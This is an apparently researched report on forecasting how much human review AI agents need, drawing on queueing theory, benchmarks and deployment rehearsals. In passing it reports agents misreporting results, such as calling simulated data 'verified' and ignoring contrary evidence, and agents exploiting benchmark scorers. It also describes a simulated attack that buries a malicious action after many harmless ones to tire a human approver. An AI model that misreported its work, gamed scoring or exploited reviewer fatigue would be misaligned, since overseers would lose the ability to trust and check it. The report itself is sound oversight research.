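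Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026, *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*) derived an exact formula for the best interval between checks when a failed check means redoing the whole segment, possibly more than once. It gives 20 steps for the example. They tested it on 16-step chains of arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which got about 5% of steps wrong. When a check took as much work as one, four or sixteen steps, the interval they tried that needed the least total work was 4, 8 or 16 steps respectively, as they had predicted. A program did the checking without mistakes, which human checkers cannot do.

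Real steps also differ in difficulty. The algorithm in *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) gives each step its own success rate and works backwards from the end to find the least burdensome set of checks. In a five-step example, the first two steps succeed 70% of the time and the rest 85% or 90%. The algorithm places checks after steps two, three and five.

Zhou and colleagues compared their schedules with a single check at the end. Their 48 participants supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Every run in the comparison contained an error. The extra checks reduced the average completion time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. The time fell by about 29% when the error came early, but rose by 4.5% when it came late. The benefit would be smaller for an agent that often makes no errors.

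These figures also include the time the agent spent working, which was 78% of the total. Participants saved about four seconds per task on finding errors but spent more time on checks. Most of the saving came from spending less time waiting for the agent to redo its work, and the review burden itself may not have fallen.

### How many reviewers to hire

Total review hours do not show how long cases will wait for a reviewer. Suppose one person works 160 hours a month and only handles escalated refunds. If the agent escalates 6% of its 10,000 monthly refunds and reviewing those cases takes 120 hours, the reviewer is busy 75% of the time. Some cases will arrive while the reviewer is busy, so a queue forms even though the reviewer has spare time overall.

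For one reviewer and cases that arrive at random, the average wait is

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × s

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, s is the average review time, and v measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). This is the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which Bartolucci and Vivo apply to AI-assisted work. The table uses v = 1, a common textbook assumption, and also shows the corresponding result for two reviewers who share a queue.

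| Escalation rate | Review hours per month | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 120 | 36 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 7.2% | 144 | 108 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 8% | 160 | Grows without limit | 4 minutes |

If the agent escalates 8% of cases, the reviewer has no spare time to clear a backlog. A manager who forecast 7.2% would have underestimated the hours by only a tenth, but the wait would keep growing as long as the rate stayed at 8%. At 8.5%, the backlog would grow by about 50 cases every month.

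California will allow companies 15 minutes to connect a customer stuck with a chatbot to a person. To keep the average wait within that limit, a company with one reviewer could handle an escalation rate of only about 4.4%, and nearly a third of the escalated cases would still wait longer. If the company hired a second reviewer, the two could spend their idle time on audits and corrections, which take another 138 hours a month in the refund example. They would have to put that work aside whenever an escalation arrived, or the waits would be longer than those in the table.

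Waits also depend on how much review times vary. If every review took exactly 12 minutes, the waits for one reviewer would be half as long, and if v were 3, they would be twice as long. AI can increase this variation. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, a manual task takes an hour on average, with little variation. With AI, a person spends half an hour checking a draft, but 15% of drafts contain an error that gets past the check and takes more than two hours to fix. The average falls to 51 minutes, but if a task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives a wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 minutes without it. AI shortens the wait only when the team would be busy more than about 76% of the time without it.

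A queue also changes which cases are worth reviewing. Each review delays every case behind it, so it causes more total delay when the queue is long. Early research on learning to defer treated the burden of a review as fixed, and Wang and Rachev (2026) criticise this assumption in *Operating Imperfect AI*. They prove in a model with several reviewers that the best policy escalates fewer cases as the backlog grows and more when the AI becomes less reliable. Beyond a certain workload and level of unreliability, any policy that meets the safety standard makes the queue grow endlessly.

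Risky cases and long queues may occur together. Bartolucci and Vivo calculated what happens when risky drafts become more common and reviewers respond in the most economical way. The extra work made reviewers' time more valuable, and the minimum error risk at which they checked a draft rose from 11% to 33%. This result doesn't come from observing real reviewers, but it describes a plausible way for a staffing forecast to go wrong. Because a team's hours are limited, its recorded review time may look normal while overload causes it to miss errors.

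### How many agents one person can supervise

Research on robots approaches the same limit from the supervisor's side. Fan-out is the number of robots that one operator can handle. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) attributes the measure to Olsen and Goodrich (2003) and defines it as

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long the operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops too far, and interaction time is how long each intervention takes. Suppose a coding agent takes a minute per step and stops every 32 steps for a five-minute check. Ignoring rework, one person could supervise (32 + 5) / 5, or about seven, such agents.

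That figure is an upper limit, because with seven agents the supervisor would be busy about 95% of the time and agents would often stand idle waiting for a check. The interaction time also has to include working out what an agent has been doing. In the drone trials in *FleetScape* (2026), each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Sending a drone back up took the pilot about 5 seconds, taking manual control took 38, and replanning a route took 51. These timings imply a fan-out of roughly nine to twelve.

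Other estimates of fan-out vary widely. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood found it levelled off at about eight simulated robots in a search task. In the search-and-rescue experiment in *Plan or not* (2014), fan-out was 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not. An organisation therefore has to time its own agents and staff instead of using a ratio measured elsewhere.

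Even good timings give only an average workload. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much help one robot needed on four tasks and estimated that ten robots would keep an operator busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time. These averages don't limit how many robots may call for help at once. Agents that start together and run into the same broken website are likely to need help at the same time, so the queueing formula, which assumes independent arrivals, would underestimate the wait.

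### When reviewers tire

The formulas so far assume that the reviewer's last check of the day is as good as the first. Turan (2026) drops that assumption in *Oversight Has a Capacity* and finds that escalating every action can be less safe than escalating about two thirds of them. The paper combines measurements of an automatic guard with a simulation of the human reviewer.

Turan labelled 125 possible actions by a coding agent, choosing many difficult ones, such as disguised deletion commands and harmless commands that look alarming. Of these, 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should have been blocked. A guard used fixed rules and a small Anthropic model to score each action's risk from 0 to 100, and escalated those above a threshold. These scores are real measurements. To catch every dangerous action, the guard had to escalate nearly all the safe ones too.

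Turan also measured how much reviewers agreed about risk, using language models playing three characters as the reviewers. Their agreement score was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic character called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called only 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than the models did.

The tiring reviewer exists only in the simulation. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

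reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

In Turan's model, a reviewer's reliability is 100% up to a capacity of C reviews, then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. If C is 25, reliability is 60% after 45 reviews. Turan tried three values of C.

| Reviews before tiring | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
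|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety peaks below full escalation because reviewing harmless actions uses up attention that the reviewer needs for dangerous ones. Turan acknowledged that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and knew of no such curve measured on people reviewing agents' actions. Experiments are needed to show whether real reviewers tire in this way. The percentages are specific to a weak guard and a deliberately difficult set of actions, so they are not suitable targets for an escalation rate.

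The result also depends on the order of the reviews. If the reviewer could start with the riskiest actions, adding harmless ones at the end would not make the earlier checks worse. An audit team can sort its work this way, but someone approving live actions has to review them roughly in the order they arrive.

An attacker could exploit this by placing a malicious action after many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation with a capacity of 25, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions when the guard escalated 88% of routine actions. When the guard escalated 26%, the reviewer didn't tire until about 100 harmless actions. With enough harmless actions, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time against either guard.

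Turan's curve gives another reason to hire a second reviewer for the refunds. At 8% escalation, one person handles 40 cases in a working day. If attention recovers overnight, that reviewer catches on average 94% of errors with a capacity of 25, but 77% with a capacity of 10. Two people with 20 cases each would catch all the errors if their capacity is 25 and about 95% if it is 10. The staffing decision therefore depends on reviewers' capacity, which the company can learn only by testing its own reviewers over a full day's work.

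## Benchmark measurements of agent reliability

The share of benchmark tasks that an agent fails can serve as an estimate of F, the failure rate in the escalation formula. Running each task several times shows whether the agent always fails the same tasks or can fail any of them. The logs of failed runs show when errors first occur, which helps evaluators decide when a person should check the agent's work.

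### Timing tasks by human effort

METR has enlarged the suite of tasks it uses to estimate time horizons since Ord analysed the results. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes a suite of 228 software tasks. METR paid professionals to attempt them, typically about four people per task, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For the 29% of tasks without usable timings, it used an expert's estimate. Each agent attempts every task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and a program scores the results. METR's staff also check for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring program instead of doing the work.

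METR then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. If p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and h is the 50% horizon, the curve is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β × log2(h/t)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In August 2025 METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, a figure that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes from METR's report. Together the two horizons imply a β of about 0.56, and the curve then gives 88% success on a 12-minute task. If refunds behaved like METR's tasks, this agent would get about 1,200 of the 10,000 refunds wrong.

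METR's success rates probably don't apply directly to a clerk's work. The people METR timed were new to each task, so a refund that takes an experienced clerk 12 minutes may correspond to a much longer task on METR's scale. If a newcomer would need an hour for the same refund, the predicted success rate on METR's curve is only 66%. METR also expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable kinds of work.

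Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI systems and found that difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. For a task in that range, such as a 12-minute refund, length is therefore a poor predictor of whether the agent will succeed. They also conclude that increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

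Uncertainty in the human timings also makes the horizons uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but barely change how fast they double. A staffing forecast needs a single horizon, which is therefore less safe to use than the trend.

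### When models outgrow the tasks

METR's published estimates have risen quickly, and much faster at 50% than at 80% for the three models below.

| Model | Date of estimate | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |

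Over these eleven months, the 50% horizon grew about fifteenfold and the 80% horizon about fourfold. A constant hazard rate would have put the last 80% figure at 4.7 hours. METR describes the two trends as very similar across its data, so part of the gap may be noise. The 80% column is more useful for forecasting review, though an agent still fails one in five tasks of that length.

The last row is also the least certain. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting on 3 March 2026. Two days later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the suite has few very long tasks, that many of the human completion times for those tasks are guesses, and that the best models now solve nearly everything in the suite. According to METR's *February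 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less.

A few results could already shift the curve when the models were weaker. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its fitted 50% horizon was only 59 minutes because it solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve. The essay criticizes drawing large conclusions from just 14 tasks. With so few, one changed result moves the success rate by about seven percentage points.

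Since May 2026, METR has warned that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with this suite. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of the suite's hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities, though the model still sometimes misread nuanced instructions. In September, METR (2026) assessed the next version, Mythos 5.1, mainly using information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests itself.

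METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, uses an updated suite that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models still did worse than people on open-ended work that calls for judgement. At that rate of doubling, the task length measured in August would be about half the length measured in December, so a company that takes a failure rate from a benchmark should check which model produced it.

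### Repeating the same task

An average success rate can hide an agent that gets a task right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday. In June 2024 Yao, Shinn and colleagues published *τ-bench*, a test in which an agent serves simulated retail and airline customers and must leave the company's database in the correct state. They introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that the agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If the agent has succeeded on c of n runs at a task, the estimate for that task is

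C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. Six successes in eight runs give a pass^2 of 15/28, or 54%. The older, similarly named pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time on every task has a pass@4 of 97% and a pass^4 of 13%. A vendor could quote pass@4, but pass^4 is closer to what staff who work with the agent need to know.

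GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, solved about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on average, but its chance of solving the same task in all of eight attempts (pass^8) was under 25%. Those scores are two and a half years old. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 98.7% for GPT-5.2 on the telecom tasks of τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench.

A high average success rate limits how low pass^k can be. For a given average, pass^k is lowest when the agent is equally likely to fail each task, and highest when it always fails the same tasks and always passes the rest.

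| Average success | Lowest possible pass^8 | Highest possible pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 2% | 61% |
| 90% | 43% | 90% |
| 98.7% | 90% | 98.7% |

GPT-4o's result was well above the lowest value, so some tasks were much harder for it than others. METR found the same with GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

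How much review a 90% success rate requires at the refund company depends on whether the agent's errors are spread across all refunds or concentrated in one type. Suppose agent A has a 90% chance of getting any refund right on each run, while agent B always gets nine types of refund right and always gets a tenth, equally common type wrong. If each agent processes 10,000 refunds a month, running each one once, both make about 1,000 mistakes. The company could instead run each refund twice before issuing the money and send it to staff if the results differ. With agent A, staff would review 1,800 refunds, which takes 360 hours at 12 minutes each, and at most 100 wrong refunds would go through. With agent B, the two runs always agree, so all 1,000 mistakes would go through. But once the company has identified the type that agent B gets wrong, it can send those 1,000 refunds straight to staff,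 which takes 200 hours and leaves no errors if staff handle them correctly.

A high pass^k means that failures are concentrated in particular tasks, which reduces review only if someone can identify those tasks beforehand.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, proposes twelve measures in four groups: whether repeated runs agree, whether the agent can handle reworded requests and faulty tools, whether its confidence predicts its failures, and how much harm its errors do. Across 14 models, the researchers found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Stronger models have come out since, so the finding needs to be retested. The confidence measures matter most for review burden because they directly measure the signal used to route work to human reviewers.

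### Where errors enter a run

A benchmark score records only that a run failed. In a November 2026 study of 95 failed runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for the earliest error whose consequences reached the final result. In the 88 runs from their larger source, this error occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. For example, a 100-step job might go wrong at step 18 and look normal until step 85.

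The logs contained evidence against the error in 68 runs (72%). In 41 of these, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in another 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. Together these make up 88% of the runs with evidence. In one case, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

In about half of the 88 runs, a check one fifth of the way through would have come after the error, with four fifths of the work still to do. This is a good reason to check the log midway instead of waiting for the final answer. The formula for the best checking interval assumes that every step is equally likely to go wrong. If errors cluster near the start, as they did here, the first check should come earlier than the formula gives.

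Early checks are still not always worth making. Suppose a check at step 20 of a 100-step job takes five minutes and catches half of the errors that would otherwise ruin the run. If each step takes staff a minute to redo, every catch saves about 80 minutes, so the check saves time only if more than 12.5% of runs would otherwise fail. The check could also come too soon, because the contrary evidence was already in the log when the error entered in only 32 of the 68 runs. In the other 36, it appeared later.

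The reviewer also needs to correct the source of the fault. In 56 of the 95 runs, that was the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so returning to an earlier saved state would only have repeated the fault. Wang, Wen and colleagues estimated that an independent AI judge reading the unused evidence could have addressed 74% of the failures, and human review 33%. They did not rerun the agents with either control, so these figures are informed guesses. If they are roughly right, a company could have software read the logs and call a person only when it finds a contradiction.

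The sample is narrow. Both collections of runs date from 2025, and most of the runs come from teams of agents answering research questions. In 92 of the 95 runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so they provide little evidence about agents that issue payments. Nobody measured Claude's agreement with human annotators on the same task, although it placed the error within one step of an existing human label in 59% of the 88 runs. The study did not include logs of successful runs. If those contain as many apparent contradictions as the logs of failed runs, an alarm based on contradictions would mostly waste reviewers' time.

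The study also found a fault in the benchmark data. In 26 of 58 runs by one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and in 25 of them the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed another agent, usually the web-browsing one, for 21 of those 25 failures. A researcher comparing models should exclude such runs, but a forecaster should count them if the company will use the same harness, because someone will have to deal with crashes too.

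### How many tasks a test needs

Suppose the refund company wants evidence that its agent fails less than 1% of the time. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.99^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. If the agent completes 299 tasks without a failure, the company can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. For other limits, the number of successes needed is approximately three divided by the limit, or about 150 for a limit of 2% and 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%.

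Allowing one failure raises the number of tasks needed for the 1% limit from 299 to 473, and allowing two raises it to 628. The company has to choose the number of tasks before testing starts, because an agent that is tested until it passes will eventually pass by chance.

Good agents often fail a test that requires them to complete 299 tasks without a mistake. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of passing, and one with a rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance. A company that wants to avoid rejecting good agents therefore needs a larger test that allows a few failures.

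The 299 tasks must also be different cases, drawn at random from the work the agent will do. If 1% of real refunds involve a currency conversion that the agent always gets wrong, a test of 50 refunds will probably include none of them, no matter how often the company repeats it. METR (2026) similarly estimated that measuring 99% horizons would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths.

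A test of 99% reliability would need almost perfect marking. If 2% of the tasks are broken or have wrong answers, a flawless agent scores 98%, and METR would estimate its 99% horizon as zero. A company that marks its test against clerks' past decisions has the same problem whenever the clerks made mistakes. Someone has to check each apparent failure by hand before it counts against the agent.

Showing that serious failures are rare enough takes an impractical amount of testing. In RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no more deadly than human drivers in the United States, whose rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

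In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimated the probability that a model would respond harmfully to each query in a small test. A query with a one-in-a-million probability would almost certainly look safe in an ordinary test. They found that the highest probabilities in a sample rise predictably as the sample grows, and used this pattern to forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

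A company could try something similar by repeating its riskiest refunds many times. This is harder with agents than with single answers, because each run is a long chain of actions and costs more to repeat. The forecast is also reliable only if future cases resemble the tested ones. If a new kind of fraud appears after release, the old sample contains no near misses that could be used to predict it.

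### What benchmark tasks leave out

A benchmark's mix of tasks rarely matches an organisation's own. Test designers prefer hard tasks, because easy ones don't separate good models from weak ones. Suppose an agent succeeds on 99% of simple refunds and 60% of disputed ones. It would fail 20.5% of a benchmark in which half the cases are disputes, but only 2.95% of a company's refunds if 5% of them are disputed. A company that handles 10,000 refunds a month and relied on the overall benchmark score would expect 2,050 wrong refunds and get about 295. It can correct for this by reweighting the scores to match its own mix of cases, if the benchmark reports results by type of case.

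The published test closest to the refund example is in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), which gave models 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated seller of computer parts. In December 2025 the best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of them. With 150 tasks, sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 32% to 48%. The choice of tasks also matters a lot, and people with customer-support experience wrote these to include awkward cases. Models have improved since then too, so 40% is not a good estimate of how many of a company's own cases would fail.

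In one failed task, a customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", whose name appeared as one word in the shop's database. Several models searched for the two-word name, found nothing and told the customer that the shop didn't carry the cards. Nothing in that reply looks wrong, so an auditor would have to repeat the search to catch the mistake.

Tidy test tasks also make agents look more reliable than they are. METR's researchers found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when the researchers judged the quality of the whole result instead of running automatic tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's scale with those that OpenAI and Google found in their own internal work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam had to convert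 scores from a different capability index, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Most of these tests don't include reviewers, so an agent that stops and asks for help on a hard case usually scores no better than one that guesses wrong. At the refund company, asking for help takes 12 minutes, while a wrong guess takes 30 minutes and leaves a customer unhappy. Rehearsals on an organisation's own cases, like those in *READY or Not*, can include reviewers.

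Benchmark success rates do not reflect how serious each failure is. A wrong refund of $5 and a wrong refund of $5,000 each count as one failed task. A benchmark would rank an agent that fails on 1% of refunds above one that fails on 3%, but the first may need more review if it fails mostly on the largest refunds and the second fails only on small ones.

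## Rehearsing the deployment on past or held-out cases

An organisation that has kept records of its work can test an agent on cases it has already settled and count how many would have gone to a person. Two studies from 2026 forecast the review load this way. Pal and Bhattacharya made their forecast before any agent existed, using a log of what people and software had done. Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, ran 16 agents on 750 cases, then tested different review thresholds on the saved results.

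### An escalation gate built from a purchasing log

The purchasing log records orders from creation to payment. Pal and Bhattacharya sorted its 1.6 million events into 668 situations by the latest event, the kind of item, the invoice-checking rules, the order's value, and whether a person or software was acting. The log shows how often each situation came up and what happened next.

The escalation gate sends rare, high-value and ambiguous steps to a person. A step is rare if its situation came up fewer than 50 times. To judge value, the gate scores each situation's average order value relative to the highest such average, on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1, and escalates steps that score above 0.6. If the highest average were $1 million, the gate would escalate steps in situations where the average order exceeded about $4,000.

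The gate measures ambiguity by Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p × log2(p)

p is the share of past occurrences in which a given action came next, and the sum runs over all the actions. If the same action always follows, H is zero. Two equally common actions give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. The next action was hardest to predict after a change to an order's approval, where H was 3.19 bits, about the same as for nine equally likely actions.

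The table shows what the agent could do without a person under two entropy limits.

| Entropy limit | Steps without escalation | Whole cases without escalation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 72.2% | 49.6% |
| 1.5 bits | 53.3% | 7.1% |

Tightening the limit by half a bit removes about a quarter of the agent's steps but nearly all of the cases it could finish alone. This happens because a small number of frequent situations, such as recording a delivery or an invoice, have an entropy between the two limits. In the most recent fifth of the cases, 33 such situations made up 13.4% of decisions, but 69.1% of cases included at least one. A company that wants fewer escalations should start with these situations, for example by giving the agent the information staff use to decide what comes next.

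These shares count the steps the gate permits, including steps the agent may get wrong. Under a 2-bit limit, the agent can act alone even where four actions have been equally common. In those cases, its best guess would match the record only a quarter of the time.

The same counts give the cost of oversight. Suppose a case has T decisions on average and people take H of them, which leaves T − H for the agent. If a decision costs c_A when the agent takes it and c_H when a person does, then

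cost per case = c_A × (T − H) + c_H × H = c_A × T + (c_H − c_A) × H

To find H, the number of human touches per case, the forecaster counts how often past cases entered a situation that the gate escalates. Pal and Bhattacharya also add a penalty for every wrong step the agent takes alone. Without this penalty, a gate that never escalates would score best.

### Testing the forecast on later cases

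Pal and Bhattacharya then built the gate from the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the remaining 50,347, using their simulated agent that takes the most common next action. At the 2-bit limit, they predicted that the agent would match the log on 67.5% of the steps it took alone, but it matched on 63.7%.

A case counted as safely completed if every step either went to a person or matched the log. The product formula predicted the chance of this by multiplying the agent's chances of a match at each step, treating escalated steps as certain to be right.

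| Entropy limit | Touches per case | Predicted safe completion | Actual safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| 2 bits | 2.26 | 40.4% | 49.6% |
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 35.4% | 45.2% |

(The 49.6% here is a different quantity from the 49.6% of cases without an escalation in the full log. The match is a coincidence.)

The agent did worse than predicted on single steps but completed more cases than predicted. The product formula underestimated completion because it treats steps as independent. In the purchasing log, a case that stayed on the usual route tended to remain predictable, so one correct step made the next more likely to be correct.

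The number of touches was less predictable. In the full log, the 2-bit gate escalated 27.8% of steps, or about 1.5 touches per case. The held-out cases needed 2.26 touches each, about 50% more. The later orders may have differed from the earlier ones. A company would notice such a difference only if it split its records by date, as Pal and Bhattacharya did.

The table also shows when a looser gate saves time. For 10,000 cases, moving from 1.5 to 2.25 bits saves 11,200 touches but adds about 1,040 cases that do not complete safely. That is about 11 touches saved for each extra failure. If a touch takes five minutes, the looser gate reduces total work only if repairing a failed case takes less than 54 minutes on average.

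### Past decisions as a yardstick

At the 2-bit limit, 42.3% of the held-out cases never triggered the gate, but only 16.1% both avoided it and matched the log at every step. The agent therefore differed from the log in most of the cases it handled alone. Its error rate is probably lower than this mismatch rate, because two clerks may do the same tasks in a different order. Some log entries, such as a supplier issuing a debit memo, also aren't the company's decisions, so failing to predict them isn't a mistake.

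Scoring an agent by how often it matches past human decisions can also overstate its accuracy, since it gets credit for repeating a clerk's mistake. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* compared a language model's choices with those of doctors on 493 past hospital admissions. The model followed the benchmark antibiotic guidelines more often than the doctors did, so scoring it by agreement with the doctors would have marked some guideline-following choices as errors. The study did not measure whether patients would have done better with the model's choices. A company can reduce such scoring errors by having experts judge a sample of the disagreements without telling them which answer came from the agent.

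Two features of the simulation make the agent look safer than a real one would be. Every escalated step counts as correct, so the gate could reach 100% safe completion by escalating everything. After each wrong step, the simulation also puts the agent back on the path the real case took. A real agent that paid the wrong invoice would have to continue from there and might need several more touches.

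The audit is still useful as an early check on a process. It needs few resources and shows where past practice gives an agent too little guidance. But it cannot forecast the reviews that a particular language model would need, because the audit did not use one.

### Choosing how much to review

Chatrath and colleagues tested real agents on cases with reference answers. In one type of case, the agent searched a patient's record to decide whether the patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It could answer yes or no, or say that data were missing or that the case was medically ambiguous, and it had to state its confidence as a percentage. Under the review rule, every answer below a confidence threshold goes to a person.

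They split the 750 cases randomly into two halves of 375. On the development half, they searched for the threshold that met the reliability target with the least review. They then froze that threshold and tested it on the held-out half. Tuning and testing on the same cases would make the threshold look better than it is, because the search selects whichever threshold happened to do well on those cases.

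Overall reliability is easiest to follow in counts. On the held-out half, the threshold for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 sent 111 cases to a person. It accepted the other 264, of which about 221 were right. If people get 90% of their 111 cases right, they add about 100 more. That makes 321 correct answers out of 375, or 85.6%. The formula for overall reliability gives the same result:

0.704 × 83.7% + 0.296 × 90% = 85.6%

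The accuracy of the accepted cases is estimated from 264 cases. With 95% confidence, the true rate is at least 79.5%. Using that figure in the formula lowers the estimate of overall reliability to 82.6%, and a system qualifies only if this lower bound reaches the target. The main target was 76%, so Sonnet 5 passed by 6.6 percentage points.

A threshold that barely reaches 76% on the development half often falls short on the other half, especially when the test uses the lower bound. Chatrath and colleagues therefore required 81% on the development half, a safety margin of five points. Across 31 targets and 16 systems, 95% of the chosen thresholds qualified with the margin, compared with 46% without it.

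The table shows six of the systems at the 76% target. The last column gives the lowest review success rate at which each system would still qualify.

| System | Share reviewed | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Break-even review success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | 66.1% |
| Sonnet 5 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
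| GLM-5.2 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | None |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on the development half (72.8% and 72.5%), but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends converting review rates into an expected number of cases. A hospital with 1,000 audits a month would expect to review 392 with GPT-5.4 and 296 with Sonnet 5.

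Sonnet 5's confidence predicted its mistakes better than GPT-5.4's did, but both were weak signals. A randomly chosen right answer from Sonnet 5 had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 68% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% for guessing. The published accuracy figures imply that about 55% of the answers each system sent for review were already right, so those reviews were unnecessary.

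The two systems were also less evenly matched than the headline figures suggest. The same figures imply that Sonnet 5 was right about 75% of the time on the held-out half and GPT-5.4 about 69%. Over all 750 cases, Sonnet 5 was nearly three points ahead. Their near-equal accuracy on the half used to set the thresholds was partly an accident of the split, though the review shares still follow from those thresholds.

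A more informative confidence signal does not always mean less review at a given target. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate on the development half, and Qwen's confidence was more informative, but Qwen needed review on 61.9% of cases and MiniMax on 33.9%. Many of Qwen's answers shared the same confidence level, so the lowest threshold that met the requirement sent far more cases to people than necessary and gave a reliability of 87.4%.

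### Why two systems failed to save review safely

GLM-5.2 needed the least review of all 16 systems, and its estimated reliability was just above the target, but it failed because its lower bound was 72.5%. Better reviewers would not have changed the result, since they would see only 41 of the 375 cases, and getting all 41 right would raise the lower bound by only about a point. GLM-5.2 had tied for the highest accuracy on the development half, at 75.7%, which led to a threshold that was too lenient. The held-out figures imply that its accuracy fell to about 71% on the other half.

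A margin of 7.5 points would have given GLM-5.2 a threshold that passed, with 32% of cases reviewed. But a company that learns this from the held-out half needs new cases to confirm it. A company that tests 16 agents and picks the one with the best held-out result also needs new cases, because the 95% confidence applies only to a single agent and target chosen in advance.

Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro has a different problem. It used only five confidence levels, which left few possible thresholds. The only one that reached 81% on the development half sent every case to people, which makes the agent's answers irrelevant to the reliability figure. This doesn't prove that the agent was useless. At a lower target, Chatrath and colleagues tested a threshold that sent 33.6% of its cases to people, and the lower bound on the held-out half was 80.8%. That would also have met the 76% target, but the selection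 rule had already excluded that threshold.

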